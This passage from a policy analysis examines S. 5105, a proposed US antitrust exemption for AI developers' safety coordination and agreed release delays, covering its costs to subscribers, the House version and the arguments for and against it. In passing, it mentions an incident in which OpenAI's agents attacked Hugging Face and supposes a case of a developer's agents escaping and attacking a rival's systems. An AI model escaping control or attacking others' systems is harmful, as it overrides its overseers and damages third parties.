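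Distillation raises the same problem, because developers who help each other stop a Chinese company from copying their models protect both national security and their own revenue. The bill at least limits which copiers they can cooperate against. Copying by a French or American rival isn't a covered risk unless it creates one of the other listed dangers.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so it doesn't stop anyone from suing. Developers would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. This burden is much lighter than the European one because they would have to prove why they delayed a model, not how much safer the delay made anyone. Meeting minutes and test results could be enough to prove their reasons. Developers would still have to hand over documents and might spend years in court, so the bill offers less certainty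 than an exemption that blocked lawsuits would.

S. 5105 probably wouldn't end the subscribers' lawsuit over the September exchange of essays and posts. The bill has no clause applying it to past conduct. The defendants also deny, or at least haven't admitted, agreeing to a delay, so they are unlikely to have given notice of one.

### Whose benefit counts

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an exempt agreement if the participants can't prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the agreement, whatever its purpose, is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Neither ground depends on losses to customers.

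In the main example, a three-month delay costs subscribers $600 million. The fall in the chance of disaster that would justify it depends on who counts:

| Rule | Fall needed |
|---|---|
| Subscribers must be fully compensated | 2 percentage points |
| Benefits to all residents count | 0.6 points |
| Benefits to everyone in the world count | 0.15 points |
| S. 5105 | None, if the risk doesn't rise |

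Under S. 5105, the delay, or even a much longer one, would stay lawful even if the repair turned out to be useless. A twelve-month delay would cost subscribers $2.4 billion. If it lowered the risk by one point, residents as a whole would be $1.4 billion worse off, but the attorney general couldn't use that loss as grounds to object.

The test of overall risk does catch bad cases of leakage. In the earlier calculation with five developers, total risk rose when the outsider was already the most dangerous developer and its risk went from 5% to 10%. A court could stop an agreement like that, but not the version in which the outsider's risk went from 1% to 2%, because the total still fell.

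But the test depends on the same estimates that make AI risk so hard to weigh in Europe and Britain. It also leaves room for politics, because Chinese development of dangerous AI is a covered risk. An attorney general who disliked a slowdown could argue that almost any delay helps China catch up. Subscribers couldn't make that argument, because only the attorney general can use this ground. Even if the attorney general won an injunction, subscribers couldn't collect damages on this ground, because it removes only the developers' protection against court orders.

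The public might never learn of a delay, because the Justice Department would have to withhold the notices and the developers could publish them but wouldn't have to. The department could use the notices only to decide whether to seek an injunction. There is good reason to hide the details of a model that can help build a weapon, but less reason to hide that three companies have agreed to wait until March. A hospital that knew about the danger could use the time to prepare, and outside researchers could tell the department if they thought the delay was pointless.

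### Foreign companies and state law

S. 5105 uses the 2015 cybersecurity Act's definitions of "non-Federal entity" and "foreign power". The exemption covers any non-Federal entity, including private companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments. It excludes foreign governments and organisations they direct and control, but not other foreign companies. Mistral could therefore take part, though the exemption wouldn't protect it from the European Commission. DeepSeek could too, unless the Chinese government directs and controls it. But an American developer would hesitate to share sensitive findings with a Chinese company under a bill that treats Chinese access as a danger.

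The 2015 Act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes state antitrust law as far as it is consistent with federal law. S. 5105 adds that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". The aim is probably to stop subscribers who can't sue under the Sherman Act from bringing the same claim under California's antitrust law. But the wording is rather circular. A subscriber could argue that a state law forbidding what Congress permits conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption. Developers would answer that federal law then overrides the state law. The nonprofits' November lawsuit relies on a California law against unfair business practices, which may not count as an antitrust law.

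### The House version

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the annual defense bill. The amendment is dated 18 June, several weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the idea of exempting coordinated delay didn't come from that incident.

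| | Latta amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected steps towards a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinating and entering into agreements |
| Who receives notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Grounds for stopping it | Bad faith, or unreasonably anticompetitive acts | Failure to prove purpose, or a likely rise in overall risk |
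| Who decides | Either agency can end the exemption by its own finding | A court |

Latta's version protects developers while they discuss a delay, but it is doubtful whether it protects the promise to delay. It also gives customers some protection, because an agency could find that a twelve-month wait was unreasonably anticompetitive. That would leave developers with less certainty, and a company that mainly fears the FTC would gain little from an exemption the FTC can end by a finding.

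Schiff and Banks first used wording close to Latta's in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026. The amendment protected exchanging information about a delay. Ten days later, in S. 5105, they extended the protection to agreeing on one.

### Earlier exemptions

Lawfare had published a suggestion that Congress either widen an existing safe harbour or copy the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The sponsors of S. 5105 mostly copied that exemption, which comes from a 2015 Act. But the 2015 Act has a longer list of conduct that stays illegal, and the list applies to the whole Act. It includes exchanging customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning", both of which S. 5105 leaves out. The omission makes it easier for developers to coordinate a delay, because they can hardly do so without discussing release dates, which are future competitive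 planning. It also loosens the rules for companies that only want to exchange warnings, though they don't need to discuss release dates.

The 2015 Act had a ten-year limit, and it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. S. 5105 has no expiry date, although AI is changing much faster than cybersecurity was.

If the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covered a delay, it would only limit damages. The subscribers in the example could still recover their actual loss of $600 million, but under S. 5105 they would recover nothing. The older Act is also more transparent, because a venture that wants the limit on damages has to notify the agencies, which publish the participants' names and a general description of the work.

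The Defense Production Act is a closer model for supervised cooperation. It lets companies make voluntary agreements to help with national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Act has three safeguards that S. 5105 lacks. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do, federal officials attend the meetings, and the agreements expire unless the government renews them. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

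### The annual defense bill

The exemption's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is as part of the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Senate ordered the July amendment to "lie on the table", which here means that senators could take it up later, not that they had rejected it.

Reports in September gave different impressions of whether the exemption had been added to a defense bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the legislation was now part of a defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, though its headline says only that they sought one. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the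 defense bill, while the Senate's had only got through the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Negotiators then had to combine the two. On 4 December the final package was expected within days (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress hadn't published the text, so the public didn't know whether the exemption had survived, or in which version. Negotiators sometimes drop provisions at this stage. In 2025, for example, Nvidia led a lobbying effort that removed another of Banks's AI proposals, which would have given American companies priority access to advanced chips.

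Eastland reports that leaders had approved three measures to restrict China's access to chips and the machines that make them. Even if the exemption fails, these measures could allow participants a longer delay, because they may lengthen the participants' lead over Chinese developers.

If the exemption isn't in the defense bill, S. 5105 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control both chambers, and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

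### The case for an exemption

Banks and Schiff present their bill mainly as a defence against China. Banks wants American companies to be able to "collaboratively defend against our adversaries", and Schiff emphasises distillation. Their announcement cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of answers from American models. Campaigns on that scale are a strong reason to let developers compare records.

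Other supporters also focus on sharing information. John Connell of Google wants clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on common standards and benchmarks. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, describes the bill as an extension of the 2015 Act to AI. Denise Anderson, who runs an organisation through which health companies share security warnings, expects the bill to protect patients. This would benefit people outside the AI market if developers chose to pass their warnings on.

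Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". A developer may blame antitrust law when it is staying silent to protect its reputation, and an exemption would show whether the law was the real reason.

None of these arguments is about agreements to delay model releases, and the sponsors' summary of key provisions does not mention delay. The main public argument for exempting such agreements comes from Amodei, though he treats a waiver as one of two options. He wrote in a footnote, quoted by Holland & Knight, that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

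Congress, unlike a judge, has a mandate to decide how much subscribers should lose to protect other people. That is a better argument for exempting delay than the sponsors of S. 5105 have offered, but the bill sets no acceptable level of risk and no limit on what customers may lose, so the developers would make those choices themselves.

### The case against

Some opponents think the exemption is unnecessary. OpenAI thinks its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing law can deal with dangerous or defective products, according to Mondaq. Miller also finds more room for joint safety work under current law than the debate suggests. These arguments are persuasive about sharing warnings and testing models, but they don't show that developers could lawfully agree on a delay, and OpenAI's talks apparently aren't about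 one.

Others think an exemption would be harmful. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging," Ferguson means that leading companies would use safety rules to keep competitors out. Some smaller technology companies share this concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) counts Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, among the industry's critics.

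The strength of this objection depends on the measure. A delay that binds only the leaders gives smaller developers time to catch up, so it would hardly protect the leaders from competition. The objection is stronger against exchanges of information and staff. If three leading developers pool their knowledge of how to control agents and keep it to themselves, a newcomer has to discover it alone. S. 5105 doesn't require them to admit anyone else. Requiring membership to be open to any developer with adequate security would answer much of the objection and make more people safer.

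The leading developers may also want to slow down for commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects burdensome rules to favour companies that can afford them. It also notes that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture's findings could still be correct, but a court should be careful about accepting them as proof that safety was the only purpose of a delay.

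Two Republican senators criticised antitrust exemptions for AI companies on 15 September (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). That same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Legislators who would rather regulate developers may see an exemption as a way to let the industry regulate itself.

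Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and favour structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Supervising the talks would meet several objections to S. 5105. An official in the room could stop a conversation that turned to prices, and customers could learn from a public summary how long a delay would last. But supervision alone doesn't make an agreement lawful, so if the developers promised each other to delay, they would still need a statute to protect them from lawsuits by their subscribers.

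### A binding law instead

Amodei thinks that regulation is the most effective way to slow development, because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. Developers that obeyed such a law wouldn't need an exemption, because they would have no agreement to defend. In the main example, a national law would prevent the leakage if the outsider were Meta or another American company, but subscribers would still lose $600 million without compensation.

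In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a detailed 269-page draft proposal. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Lehane said in September that OpenAI supported the two representatives' framework. The maximum penalty in the draft is $1 million a day, or about $90 million over three months. That may be enough to make a company publish a document, but it might not be enough to enforce a delay, since subscribers in the example would value having the new model during those months at $600 million.

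Amodei's November essay goes further. His outline includes government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a wait could hurt subscribers less than the delay in the example, because they might be able to use the new model in the meantime. They would lose out later if its successor arrived later. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these measures as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws, which the June draft would do for three years. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down isn't enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

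Meanwhile the government is relying on voluntary measures. In a June executive order, it asked developers to submit models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. On 3 December the six companies in the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord includes Meta, which was not part of the September talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave when complying becomes expensive.

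A binding American law would have gaps too. It could keep a Chinese developer from selling in the United States, but it couldn't stop the developer from publishing a model for anyone to download. A law that covered only the largest developers would miss a small one that made a dangerous discovery. People abroad would benefit from safer American models but have no say in how safe those models had to be.

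A duty to report to the government would not settle what competitors may tell each other. If a developer's agents escaped and were about to attack a rival's systems, the developer might have to inform a regulator but still be unsure whether it could legally send the rival the technical details. The exemption for exchanging information would be useful in that case even if Congress passed a law to deal with delay.
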